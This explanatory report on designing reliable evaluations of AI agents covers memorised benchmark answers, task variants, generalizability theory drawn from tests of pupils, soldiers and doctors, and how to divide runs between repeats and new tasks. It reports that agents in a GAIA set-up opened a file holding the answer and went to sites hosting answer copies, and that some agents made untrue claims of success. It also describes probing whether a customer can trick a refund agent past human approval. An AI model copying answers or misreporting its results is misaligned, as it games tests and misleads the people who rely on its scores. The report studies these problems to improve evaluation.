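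For the refund agent, the first kind of change is a new date format. The second is a customer who writes "same problem as in my last email", so the agent has to find that email. A good score on one is weak evidence that the agent can handle the other, even though both could be classed as "changed environment".

All three of Princeton's changes leave the correct outcome the same, so the study can't show whether an agent that refunds the bottle on day nine would refuse a refund on day 31. That question matters most when the agent may have seen the task before.

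### Remembered answers

Language models learn from web text, which can include published test tasks and their answers. A model trained on these may reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out. SWE-bench, for example, takes its tasks from real software projects, where the developers' fixes are public.

Repeating a task doesn't reveal whether an agent has memorized the answer, and rewording the task may not either. If the water-bottle task had been on the web for a year, an agent might have learned that it ends with a refund of $54.04. It could then pass fifty repeats and fifty rewordings without ever checking the delivery date. Moving the date to day 31, when a refund is no longer due, would expose the problem because the agent would still issue one.

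Testers can avoid tasks with published answers by writing new tasks after the model's training has ended, by keeping tasks hidden, or by generating them from a template. In 2024, *GSM-Symbolic* used templates to change the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating tests for agents, partly because this also makes the answers harder to look up.

Each method has a weakness. New tasks stop being new once a later model has trained on them. Hidden tasks may leak, since a tester who uses a provider's model has to send the tasks to that provider. Generated tasks share a template, and an agent can learn to handle the template but still fail on requests that real customers write.

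An agent with access to files or the web can also find answers during the test. When Rabanser and colleagues checked their GAIA set-up, they found a file containing the correct answer in a folder the agent could open. File names revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and many agents had gone straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The team removed the answers and the benchmark's name, and blocked the common sites. The figures in Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, where the ratios for rewording run from 0.60 to 0.94, come from before these repairs, so some of the agents may have copied answers.

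Raj and colleagues report that leading models solved about 77% of SWE-bench's tasks as of February 2026, but 36% on SWE-bench-Live, which its makers keep updating with new tasks. They take the gap as a sign of possible contamination, meaning that test material was in the models' training data. But they took both numbers from other sources, and they don't show that the numbers come from the same models and scaffolds, or that the new tasks are as easy as the old ones. Some of the 41-point gap may well be due to memory, but we can't tell from this comparison how much.

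A fairer comparison uses an older model as a control. Suppose the shop published fifty requests in January and wrote fifty more in September. It could run both sets on two agents, one whose model finished training before January and one whose model finished that summer.

| | January requests | September requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Older agent** | 70% | 70% |
| **Newer agent** | 90% | 78% |

The older agent can't have seen either set, so its equal scores suggest that the sets are about equally hard. The newer agent's 12-point fall is then probably due to the published answers, and its real improvement is nearer 8 points than 20. If the older agent had also fallen by 12 points, harder September requests would be the more likely explanation. With only fifty requests in each set, chance could still produce differences of this size, so the shop would want to test more requests.

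### When a variant isn't the same task

The main argument against variants is that a tester can't be sure what has changed. An agent may fail a reworded request because it is easily confused, or because the rewording left something out.

Some rewordings in the paper by Rabanser and colleagues change how hard the task is. In one original instruction, a passenger has three checked bags. In a reworded version, the passenger says "I'll have a few bags with me", three in total, which an agent might reasonably take to mean hand luggage. Rewording can also make a task easier. A sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one reworded version asks directly about Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. The main results use the same style of rewording as the Paris question, while the bags example comes from a stronger style.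 The paper describes only automatic checks on the rewordings, which removed stray formatting and anything shorter than ten characters.

A variant can also make the marking rule wrong. When Raj and colleagues renamed functions in a program, they had to update the names in the reference solutions too, or the tests could have rejected correct repairs. Similarly, the refund agent could be marked wrong for a correct refund if a tester changed the price of the bottle in the database but forgot to change the expected refund.

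Faults in the original tasks make all this worse, because a tester who generates five variants of a faulty task may end up with six faulty tasks. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* gives 51.6% accuracy on all 50 airline tasks, while *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 67.7% on the 26 without known errors. If both figures come from the same runs, the agent passed about a third of its attempts at the other 24. Wrong answer keys also make an agent look overconfident, as Princeton University told NIST, because a correct answer given with confidence may be marked wrong.

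Two of the shop's staff could check each variant by independently reading it and the refund policy, without seeing the expected outcome, and writing down what the agent should do. If they disagree with each other or with the marking rule, the variant needs fixing. This catches missing facts and wrong answers. It is less good at showing that two versions are equally hard for an agent, because software can fail on changes that people hardly notice, such as a new date format.

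Comparing each variant with its own original helps account for differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose the agent passes 40 of 50 originals and 36 of their reworded versions. Six requests went from pass to fail, two went from fail to pass, and 42 stayed the same. If rewording had no effect, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still happen about 29% of the time, so this is weak evidence that rewording does harm. The shop can also read the six conversations that went from pass to fail, and may find that two of the rewordings left out the order number.

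### Comparing scores over time

If the shop replaces all 50 requests every three months, it can't tell whether a lower score means a worse agent or a harder test. Test designers handle this with anchor tasks, which stay the same from one edition to the next. The shop could keep 20 of its requests and replace the other 30. Suppose the agent scored 80% on both groups last time, and now scores 80% on the anchors and 65% on the new requests. The new requests are probably harder, rather than the agent worse. If it had dropped to 65% on the anchors too, the shop should suspect that the agent had got worse, perhaps because the provider had changed the model.

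Anchors work only while they stay secret. If a new model has learned the answers to the anchors, it will do better on them than on the new requests, but the same gap would appear if the new requests were harder. The shop can tell these two cases apart by running its old agent on the new requests, as in the comparison of January and September.

The scaffold and marking have to stay the same as well. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher on CORE-Bench with a scaffold built on Claude Code than with the leaderboard's own. The score rose further after people corrected some marking errors by hand, and the HAL team declared the benchmark solved. The model and the tasks were the same throughout. If the shop changes its scaffold or corrects its marking rule, it needs to run the old agent again before comparing it with a new one.

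## Why do tests of human practical skill use many different tasks?

Suppose the shop also hires people to handle refunds, and tests every applicant on the same request, from a customer whose lamp arrived cracked. One applicant used to work in a lighting shop and handles it perfectly. Another would be better at almost everything else in the job, but has never dealt with breakages and forgets to ask for a photograph. The test ranks the weaker applicant first, and repeating it with the same request probably wouldn't correct the ranking.

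In most studies by examiners in schools, the armed forces and medicine, candidates' rankings change a lot from one practical task to the next but very little from one trained marker to another. This is the main reason practical tests use many tasks. However, most of the studies gave each task only once, which complicates the finding.

### A score as a sample

Shavelson (1991) points out in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* that an officer who watches a soldier do a few tasks wants to know how the soldier performs in general. The officer therefore has to generalise from a few observations to other tasks, days, places and observers. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a statistical method for estimating how reliable such generalisations are.

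In generalizability theory, a score is one sample from all the tasks, occasions and markers that the tester would have been equally willing to use. The tester wants to know a person's average over all of them, called the universe score, but nobody can observe it directly. Older test theory splits a score into a true score and a single error term, while generalizability theory divides the error by source. To do this, testers give a group of people the same set of tasks, have several markers mark all the work, and calculate a variance component for each source of variation.

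For the shop's applicants, the main sources would be these:

| Source of variation | Symbol | What it means for the applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | P | Some applicants are better than others on average |
| **Task** | T | Some requests are harder for everyone |
| **Marker** | M | Some markers are stricter with everyone |
| **Person by task** | PT | One applicant does better on lamps, another on gifts |
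| **Person by marker** | PM | A marker is generous to some applicants and harsh to others |
| **Person by task by marker** | PTM | Any other change in the applicants' order, including chance |

If the shop wants to hire the best applicant, it needs a relative decision, meaning one that depends only on the order of the candidates. A request that is equally hard for everyone lowers all the scores together and leaves the order alone, so T and M don't count as error. The components that combine the person with something else do count, because they can change the order. The coefficient for relative decisions is

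coefficient = P / (P + PT/t + PM/m + PTM/(t × m))

t is the number of tasks each person does, and m is the number of markers who mark each task. P appears on both the top and the bottom because the test is meant to measure differences between people. The other terms on the bottom are error. Adding tasks shrinks the PT term, adding markers shrinks the PM term, and adding either shrinks the PTM term. The result runs from 0, where the order of the scores is due to chance, to 1, where another set of tasks and markers would give the same order. Some examiners want at least 0.80 before they make important decisions about individuals.

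This is the same kind of ratio as the intraclass correlation described earlier for repeated runs, except that it compares people rather than a single agent's tasks.

*Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) applies the formula to data from a science test that California ran in 1989–90. Pupils spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations. At one they found out which materials conduct electricity, and at another they tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three markers scored each pupil's written answers from 0 to 4. The estimates were 0.298 for P, 0.493 for PT, 0.000 for PM and 0.148 for PTM.

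With one task and one marker, the coefficient is 0.298 / (0.298 + 0.493 + 0.148), or 0.32. Adding markers would shrink only the 0.148, so even an unlimited number of them would raise the coefficient to only 0.38. Nine tasks with one marker would raise it to 0.81.

Sometimes the shop needs an absolute decision, such as whether an applicant can handle refunds well enough to start on Monday. Differences in task difficulty then count as error too, because an unusually hard set of requests could fail a good applicant. In the California data, this raises the number of tasks needed for a coefficient of 0.80 from nine to ten. *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics* (Linn, Burton and colleagues, 1995) treats the likely size of the error in a score as more useful than the coefficient when there is a pass mark. By Brennan's estimates, a California pupil's average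 after 12 tasks would still be uncertain by about half a point either way, on a scale that goes up to 4.

### What the studies found

*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) applied the theory to three school tests and two tests of military work. In one military test, Marine riflemen did 35 tasks from their job, such as setting up a helicopter landing zone, installing a field telephone and giving CPR. Each task had 1 to 36 steps, and retired non-commissioned officers marked each step right or wrong. In the other, Navy machinists read gauges, operated equipment and dealt with emergencies in a ship's engine room.

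| Group | Test | Share of variation from person by task | Coefficient with one task and one marker | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **About 50 science pupils** | 2 experiments, 2 markers | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| **105 mathematics pupils** | 3 tasks, 2 markers | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| **120 California science pupils** | 5 stations, 3 markers | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| **26 Navy machinists** | 11 tasks, 2 markers | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
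| **150 Marine riflemen** | 35 tasks, 2 markers | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

In all five groups, the person-by-task component was the largest source of error. The components that involved markers alone, or markers combined with either people or tasks, were zero or negligible. Shavelson and colleagues conclude that one well-trained marker may be enough, but that a test needs many tasks. (Their figure of eight for California and Brennan's figure of nine agree, since eight tasks give a coefficient of 0.79.)

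The numbers vary a lot between groups, and it isn't clear why. The California tasks told pupils which steps to follow, while the other science experiments left them to work out their own. Shavelson and colleagues mention this and differences between the pupils as possible reasons for the gap between 48% and 82%. So anyone testing a new kind of work would need to measure how many tasks it requires, rather than assume that the range of 8 to 35 applies.

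Linn and colleagues found a similar result in an American mathematics pilot with tasks that took one to three hours each. They compared six sets of tasks. The best set would need eight tasks with two markers each to reach 0.80 on the coefficient for absolute decisions, and one of the weaker sets would fall short even with 15. Few schools could spare that much time. The California test takes less, but Shavelson and colleagues still estimate that a dependable score for one pupil would take two and a half hours.

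Supporters of practical tests had hoped to avoid the expense of using many tasks, and some argued that results varied because the tasks were too dissimilar. Shavelson and colleagues reply that results vary even when the tasks are similar. In one experiment, pupils used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six sealed boxes, and which pupils did best still varied from box to box. However, each pupil tested each box only once, so the estimated variation mixes real differences between boxes with luck, which weakens the evidence.

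Testers can usually raise the coefficient by making tasks more alike, but Brennan warns that this makes the test less valid. If the shop tested applicants on ten slightly different cracked lamps, their ranking would probably be fairly stable. The shop would have a dependable measure of how people handle cracked lamps but still know little about who can handle refunds. The theory can't determine how wide the domain should be, so the tester has to choose and defend that choice.

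The theory also does not assume that tasks will always matter most. In an invented example, Shavelson describes five soldiers who load a revolver, clear a stoppage and unload it while observers time them. The soldiers rank in the same order on all three tasks, but that order changes with the day and the observer. Adding tasks would do little to improve this test, which would need more days and more observers.

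### When markers agree about the wrong thing

The low marker variation in these studies depended on training and clear marking rules. Brennan recalls studies from 1912 and 1913 in which markers gave widely different grades to the same school essays and geometry answers. Markers also tend to agree less about portfolios, where each pupil hands in different work.

Agreement between markers can also make a test look better than it is. Examiners often check their markers by having two of them mark everyone's work on one task and correlating the marks. Because both markers see the same performance, this correlation counts person-by-task variation as a real difference between people. For the California data, Brennan's formula gives a correlation of about 0.84, but the coefficient for a pupil's general skill in science, based on one task and one marker, is 0.32. Similarly, two managers could agree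 that an applicant mishandled the cracked lamp and still be wrong about how the applicant would handle other refunds.

### Ten repeats or ten tasks?

None of the five sets of results in the table includes a second attempt at the same task, but Shavelson and colleagues have one small set of data that does. 26 pupils carried out the same two experiments in May and again in October, and wrote up what they did in notebooks. In one they tested which paper towel absorbs the most water, and in the other they tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry, and light or dark, surroundings. Two markers scored all the notebooks.

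| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| **Pupil** | 0.07 | 4% |
| **Pupil by task** | 0.63 | 32% |
| **Pupil by task by occasion** | 1.16 | 59% |
| **Everything else** | 0.11 | 6% |

The largest component comes from pupils whose results changed between occasions in different ways on different tasks, such as those who did the towels well in May and badly in October but did the opposite with the bugs. When the formula includes occasions, this component is divided by the number of tasks times the number of occasions, while the pupil-by-task component is divided only by the number of tasks.

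These estimates make it possible to compare two tests that each take ten pieces of work from a pupil, with one marker. In the first, every pupil does one experiment on ten occasions:

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.63 + 0.116 + 0.019) = 0.07 / 0.835 ≈ 0.08

In the second, every pupil does ten different experiments once each, on a single occasion:

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.063 + 0.116 + 0.028) = 0.07 / 0.277 ≈ 0.25

The last number in each bracket is the sum of the small components that involve markers and chance. Both tests divide the 1.16 by ten, but only the test with ten different experiments also divides the 0.63 by ten. Repeating one experiment, however many times, would never raise the coefficient above about 0.10.

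Both coefficients are low, and neither is a precise estimate. Two experiments are a tiny sample of school science. The pupils were also much alike, averaging about 4.5 out of 6 on both experiments, which left few differences for a test to detect. If the variance between pupils had been three times as large, the same calculations would give about 0.22 and 0.50. Several other components came out below zero, which is impossible for a real variance, so Shavelson and colleagues set them to zero. New tasks would still have an advantage as long as the pupil-by-task component is well above zero, but the size of that advantage could be very different in another group.

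### A weakness or a slip?

Suppose an applicant handles nine different requests correctly and fails the tenth, a partial refund. The applicant may not understand partial refunds, or may have misread one number and would get it right tomorrow. The shop can't tell which from one attempt, and it has the same problem when its agent fails the only partial refund in a test.

In 1997, Cronbach and three colleagues raised this objection to the 1993 findings. If everyone does each task only once, a study can't separate a person's lasting weakness on a task from whatever happened on that occasion, so it reports both as person-by-task variation. In the data from the 26 pupils, a tester without the second occasion's results would have added 0.63 and 1.16 together and attributed 91% of all the variation to differences between tasks. Nearly two-thirds of that 91% would have come from changes between May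 and October. The 82% for the larger group of science pupils comes from the same two experiments without a second attempt, so much of it may also be due to changes between occasions.

Shavelson, Ruiz-Primo and Wiley (1999), in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, reanalysed the data and agreed with the objection, concluding that both components were responsible for the large variation that the earlier work had attributed to tasks.

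The correction changes which remedies are likely to work. One suggestion in 1993 was to sort tasks into groups of similar ones and test some from each. This can cover a domain with few tasks if people have lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular kinds of task. But it may not improve accuracy if the same person's result on the same task changes from one occasion to the next. The shop could include one partial refund, one gift and one breakage in its test and still get a different ranking next week.

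The pupils seem to have changed on single experiments rather than overall, so "a bad day" doesn't quite describe what happened. Pupils who were tired or distracted in October should have done worse on both experiments, which would show up as variation from person by occasion. Shavelson and colleagues found no sign of this effect; their estimate for it was one of those that came out below zero and were set to zero. Brennan reports the same pattern in the few other science studies with more than one occasion, but warns against drawing general conclusions from so few. Such studies are rare because retesting people is difficult and expensive. Five months is also a long gap for schoolchildren, and some of the change may have been learning or forgetting.

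Using many tasks still makes sense for ranking people, despite this objection. A new task averages out slips as well as a repeat does, and it also averages out lasting weaknesses. Repeats are needed to tell whether a failure was a slip or a lasting weakness. Before the shop sends an applicant on a course about partial refunds, it should test the applicant on partial refunds again, ideally with the same task.

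### Doctors and the next patient

Medical researchers met the same problem when they looked for the general method of reasoning that makes someone a good diagnostician. In the early 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched doctors and students examine standardised patients, people trained to present the same illness in the same way each time. According to Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, everyone used roughly the same method. Within minutes they thought of several possible diagnoses, then gathered information to rule them in or out. The experts had better first ideas than the novices, but did not have them sooner or have more of them.

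The researchers also found that success on one case only weakly predicted success on another, with correlations typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Medical educators call this content specificity or case specificity. Many took it to mean that diagnosis depends on knowing about the particular illness and that general problem-solving skill helps little.

The correlation between two cases serves as the coefficient for a one-case test. If the correlation is 0.2, the formula implies that an examiner would need 16 cases to reach a coefficient of 0.80. The examiner would need ten cases at 0.3 and 36 at 0.1. The figure of 36 is close to the range that Shavelson and colleagues found for schoolchildren and servicemen.

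Medical schools dealt with this by using objective structured clinical examinations, in which candidates move between stations and do a different simulated clinical task at each. A marker fills in a checklist or gives an overall rating. A student who happens to know a lot about chest pain then has an advantage at only one station.

Examinations with only a few cases are less reliable than those with many stations. Specialists in intensive care in Australia and New Zealand take an examination in which two examiners watch them deal with two cases. Its reliability coefficient is 0.42, and it would need 11 cases to get above 0.80, according to *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*. Differences between examiners account for only 3.5% of the variation in scores, though examiners may agree partly because they can talk before recording their final marks. A similar examination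 for physicians has a coefficient of 0.38 with one 60-minute case, and 0.71 with two long cases and four short ones. The physicians' college keeps its long cases because examiners and trainees regard them as a realistic test of competence, and because preparing for them is useful training.

### How much is due to the case?

Later research has disputed how much of the variation belongs to the case. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analysed three written examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students in Canada. Each examination had about 35 cases, with one or more questions per case. If students knew some illnesses well and others badly, a student who got one question about a case right should tend to get the others right too. This happened to some extent, but the variation in a student's performance from question to question within a case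 was more than five times the variation from case to case. About 80% of the error came from questions within cases.

This makes it doubtful that the case is the natural unit of a doctor's competence. For example, a student may recognise a heart attack and then choose the wrong drug. But the students answered each question only once, so the figure for questions is ambiguous in the same way as the 1993 figures for tasks. It combines the effects of gaps in knowledge with those of guesses, misreadings and slips, and the design provides no way to separate them.

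The result doesn't support a test with few cases either. Norman and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of examination time, two or three questions per case were slightly better than one, but reliability ranged only from 0.54 to 0.58. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to another kind of written test, supports using about three questions per case because candidates find it too taxing to take in a new case for every question.

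*Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, which analyses an examination in Korea, also treats cases as a minor factor, accounting for between 0% and 2% of the variation. That figure seems to measure how much the cases differ in average difficulty. It is weak evidence against case specificity, because different students can struggle with different cases even when the cases are equally hard on average.

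Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, question whether clinical skill really varies from case to case. Scores for a student's clinical skill at several stations are more scattered than repeated measurements of a thumb with a ruler, partly because clinical skill is harder to define and the checklists capture it imperfectly. They regard this scatter as measurement error, and note that psychologists have used it to build theories of how doctors think. Examiners need a good number of stations on either view, since more stations average out both imperfect measurement and patchy knowledge. The dispute matters more to a teacher, who has to decide whether a student needs to learn about a particular illness.

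Some skills may also carry over better than others. Born, Stegers-Jager and van Andel (2022), in *Inferring signs from purposeful samples*, criticise medical education for assuming that skills carry over either fully or not at all. They expect conscientiousness and general mental ability to carry over to almost any medical setting, and cite research linking both to performance across many jobs. They expect clinical reasoning and communication to depend more on the situation, so assessors have to choose a range of situations deliberately. They propose this as a way to design assessments and did not test it on students. If they are right, the shop could judge how careful an applicant is from a handful of requests of almost any kind, but would need several partial refunds to tell whether the applicant can work one out.

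## How should an AI evaluation divide its runs between repeats and new tasks?

People are hard to retest, so examiners seldom repeat a task. An AI tester can reset the shop's database and rerun the same request a minute later. This makes it practical to measure how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between tasks and how much from differences between runs of the same task, and to divide the runs accordingly.

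If the shop wants to know how well an agent handles refunds in general, it should usually use the next run to test a new request. Repeats are better for supporting some other conclusions. In some tests, neither repeats nor new tasks help much, because the scaffold or the marking limits what the scores can show.

### Two sources of error

Suppose the shop picks N requests at random from last year's records and runs each one k times. The average score could mislead the shop for two reasons.

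The first source of error is that the shop may have picked unusually easy or hard requests. Each request has its own true success rate for this agent, and the between-task variance, B, measures how much those rates differ. Averaging N randomly chosen values divides their variance by N, so the choice of requests contributes B/N to the variance of the average success rate.

The agent may also have had good or bad luck in its runs. The within-task variance, W, measures how much single runs of a task vary around that task's true rate. Averaging k runs of each task divides W by k, and averaging over N tasks divides it by N again. Luck in the runs is independent of luck in the choice of requests, so the two contributions add up, which gives the formula met earlier in a slightly different form:

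variance of the average score = B/N + W/(N × k)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and the true average usually lies within two standard errors of the score. Adding new tasks shrinks both terms of the variance, while repeating the same tasks shrinks only the second.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the same formula and simulate 20 tasks with 20 runs each, where the tasks' true success rates could be anything from 0 to 100%. The average score was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. A tester who ignored the formula and treated the 400 runs as 400 different tasks would get a standard error of 2.5 points, making the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

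The first term drops out if the conclusion concerns only those N tasks, because chance then plays no part in choosing them. For example, a shop that wants to know whether a software update has harmed performance on its fifty standard requests can make its error as small as it likes by running enough repeats. But repeats can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks, such as a set drawn from past complaints.

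### What five repeats bought in one study

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured between-task and within-task variance for an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent attempted 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam five times each. Agents' Last Exam is a set of long professional tasks that scripts mark against experts' answers. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within tasks. They don't give the units, but the individual scores they quote fit a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit.

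Putting these variances into the formula gives the following standard errors, in percentage points:

| Design | Total runs | Error for tasks of this kind | Error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **87 tasks, one run each** | 87 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| **87 tasks, five runs each** | 435 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| **435 tasks, one run each** | 435 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The 348 extra runs reduced the error in a conclusion about tasks of this kind about as much as running 18 new tasks once each would have. Even unlimited repeats would have left an error of 4.1 points. The same extra runs cut the error by more than half for a conclusion about the 87 tasks alone.

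The 87 tasks are those, out of 108, on which the agent completed all five repeats, but these figures treat them as a random sample of a wider population. The 0.143 may include some run-to-run noise, but correcting for that would lower the errors by only about 0.1 points. If the within-task variance were twice as large, the errors in the third column would be 5.1, 4.3 and 2.3, so new tasks would still have a clear advantage.

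Running each of the 87 tasks five times showed how consistently the agent performed on the same task, which 435 different tasks could not have shown. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 all five times. The variation was concentrated in a few tasks. The median task's score had a standard deviation of 0.007 across its repeats, compared with 0.350 for the tasks whose results moved between fail, partial credit and pass.

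Sediqin and colleagues call a task "varied" if its results moved in this way, and 22 of the 87 tasks (25%) did. They then ran 50 of the 87 tasks five more times with the same set-up. They would have expected about 25% to vary again, but 46% did. Either something changed between the two rounds, or five runs are too few to say which tasks are stable. When four other agents ran the same 50 tasks, between 18% and 28% of the tasks varied for each agent.

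When a task's results varied between runs, repeats scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on average than an original pass, depending on the agent, and higher than an original failure. This is largely unavoidable, because a changed result can only be worse than a pass or better than a failure. A shop should therefore never rerun only the failures and keep the new results. An agent that passes four requests in five at random would fail ten out of fifty, pass about eight of those on the second try, and end up with a score of 96%.

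Repeating a task doesn't reveal every fault. Sediqin and colleagues also checked whether each task's own marking program reproduced the recorded pass, whether the agent had worked out its answer or just typed in a figure, and whether its claims of success were true. Of the 84 passes that five agents recorded on the 50 repeated tasks, only 19 met these three conditions and were stable. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes met all four conditions, and instability was the most common reason for rejection. The stability rule requires only that the repeats agree with one another, so it accepted one pass whose five repeats all scored zero.

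### Why more tasks can't remove the effect of a scaffold

The formula so far assumes one fixed agent. A tester comparing the underlying models also has to account for the scaffold, because a model may do well in one scaffold and badly in another.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this on 22 benchmarks using generalizability theory, which examiners apply to tests of pupils and soldiers. Nine of the benchmarks come from HAL, the Princeton leaderboard. Their data cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and almost 30,000 runs, with two or three scaffolds per benchmark. The researchers used the other 13 benchmarks, from a smaller collection called the Harbor Index, to check one of their results.

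Across the HAL benchmarks, the estimated reliability coefficients ran from 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking agents, meaning fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. The same scores can therefore be a good guide to which agent is best but a poor guide to which model is best.

The coefficient for ranking models has the same form as the one for the shop's job applicants:

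coefficient = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models, MT is the variance from different models doing better on different tasks, and MS is the variance from different models doing better in different scaffolds. R is the remaining variance, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks MT/t and R/(t × s) but doesn't change MS/s, so the coefficient can't rise above M / (M + MS/s) however many tasks are added.

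For example, the shop might test two models in a scaffold that shows delivery dates in an unusual format, which only one of the models misreads. Every request goes through that scaffold, so the other model has an advantage on all of them. Testing 5,000 requests would measure that advantage very precisely, but wouldn't show that it disappears in a scaffold with ordinary dates.

In Hardy and colleagues' data, adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.097 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, where agents use live websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. The gains are small partly because these benchmarks already have 33 to 307 tasks, and a test with only five would gain much more.

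They also estimated how similarly the same models would rank under two scaffolds. The coefficient was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published scientific results, but 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web. The Online-Mind2Web estimate used two scaffolds, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58.

A shop buying a finished agent can ignore this problem, because the scaffold comes with it. If it is instead choosing a model to build its own software around, it should try each candidate in two or three scaffolds, even if that means testing fewer requests.

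### Spreading tasks across benchmarks

A similar limit applies to claims that one model is better than another at agent work in general. All the tasks in one benchmark share its style and subject, so a model that suits it has an advantage on every task. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks across all nine HAL benchmarks would raise the coefficient for ranking models from about 0.44 to 0.75. The Harbor Index data showed the same pattern.

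Their published variance estimates show where the gain comes from. The estimates are on a statistical scale suited to pass-or-fail results, so only their relative sizes matter.

| Source of variation | Variance | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 0.61 | Nothing, since this is what the test measures |
| **Model by benchmark** | 0.27 | More benchmarks |
| **Model by scaffold** | 0.13 | More scaffolds |
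| **Model by benchmark by scaffold** | 0.30 | More benchmarks or scaffolds |
| **Model by task** | 0.77 | More tasks |
| **Everything else** | 3.29 | More tasks or scaffolds |

With one scaffold and 100 tasks from a single benchmark, these figures give a coefficient of 0.45. Unlimited tasks from that benchmark would raise it only to 0.46. Using 11 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks, 99 in all, would give 0.72.

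Breadth of this kind can also save money. The full set of HAL tests cost more than $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach a coefficient of 0.71 for $8,144. But this saving helps only those who want the broad conclusion, and a shop that cares about refunds would gain nothing by adding competitive programming to its test.

As a check, they compared their adjusted ranking of models with results on four outside benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of HAL scores. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and the advantage was not large enough to rule out chance in any of the four.

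The study has other weaknesses. Benchmark developers often build a scaffold for their own tasks, so the scaffolds are not a random sample. The coefficients would also fall if the models were closer in ability, even if the tests stayed the same. And the data contain very few repeats, the objection Cronbach and his colleagues raised about tests of schoolchildren. The 3.29 is a constant of the statistical method, and it combines run-to-run luck with lasting quirks of particular models on particular tasks. The study therefore can't show how much repeats would have helped.

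### Why more tasks can't remove a judge's preferences

Some qualities of an agent's work, such as politeness to the customer, are hard to check with a program, so testers often use another language model to score them. If that model gives higher scores to long apologies, an agent that writes them will have an advantage on every request. As with a scaffold, adding more requests won't remove the advantage, only measure it more precisely.

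Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit using about 350,000 judgments. Nine AI judges scored written answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts) on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and unlimited questions, the coefficient for ranking the systems can't exceed

S / (S + SJ)

where S is the variance between systems and SJ comes from judges favouring different systems. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, the limit was 0.60. The nine judges included an old model and a deliberately weak one, and without those and a duplicate the limit rose to 0.80. With thirty questions, a tester would still need five of the newer judges to reach a coefficient of 0.80.

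Asking four judges to choose the better of two answers, instead of giving each a mark, made a bigger difference and raised the limit to 0.99. This part of the study had only 11 systems, but even the low end of the plausible range was 0.93. In these comparisons, though, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. Testers can average this out by asking for every comparison in both orders.

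A shop that checks refunds against its database avoids these limits when marking refunds. It would still face them when marking politeness, where a second judge may help more than another hundred conversations.

### Matching the design to the conclusion

| What the shop wants to know | Where its runs should go | What it should report |
|---|---|---|
| **Does a rare or dangerous ability exist?** | Many attempts at tasks that would reveal it | pass@k |
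| **Is the agent dependable on certain tasks?** | Repeats of those tasks | pass^k |
| **Is it competent at refunds?** | Many different requests, chosen to represent the work | Average success rate |
| **Is it better than another agent?** | The same requests for both agents | Average difference per request |

For a dangerous ability, one success is enough to show that the agent has it. Suppose the shop worries that a customer could talk the agent into refunding a $340 coat without human approval. If a trick works 1% of the time, ten attempts will probably all fail, and the agent will look safe. The chance of at least one success is 63% with 100 attempts and 95% with 300. Even a 1% success rate matters because a fraudster can keep trying. The tester should also vary the trick, since 300 failures with one message are little evidence that a cleverer one would fail.

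Comparing pass@k with single-run success also helps explain why a model improved. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model called Qwen-3.8-27b on about 500 business tasks before and after extra training. Its average success rate and their estimates of its pass^k both rose. But the change in the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts was too small to distinguish from chance, and after 20 attempts the two versions were almost equal on this measure. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do.

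The same comparison shows why it helps to give both agents the same tasks. On 98 retail tasks, the original version succeeded in 64.0% of runs and the retrained one in 67.9%, each with a standard error of about 4 points. If the two versions had done different tasks, the standard error of the 3.9-point gap would have been nearly 6 points, and the gap could easily have been due to chance. Because they did the same tasks, a hard task lowered both scores, and most of that variation cancelled out. Milletarì and Kundu report a standard error of only 0.8 points for the gap.

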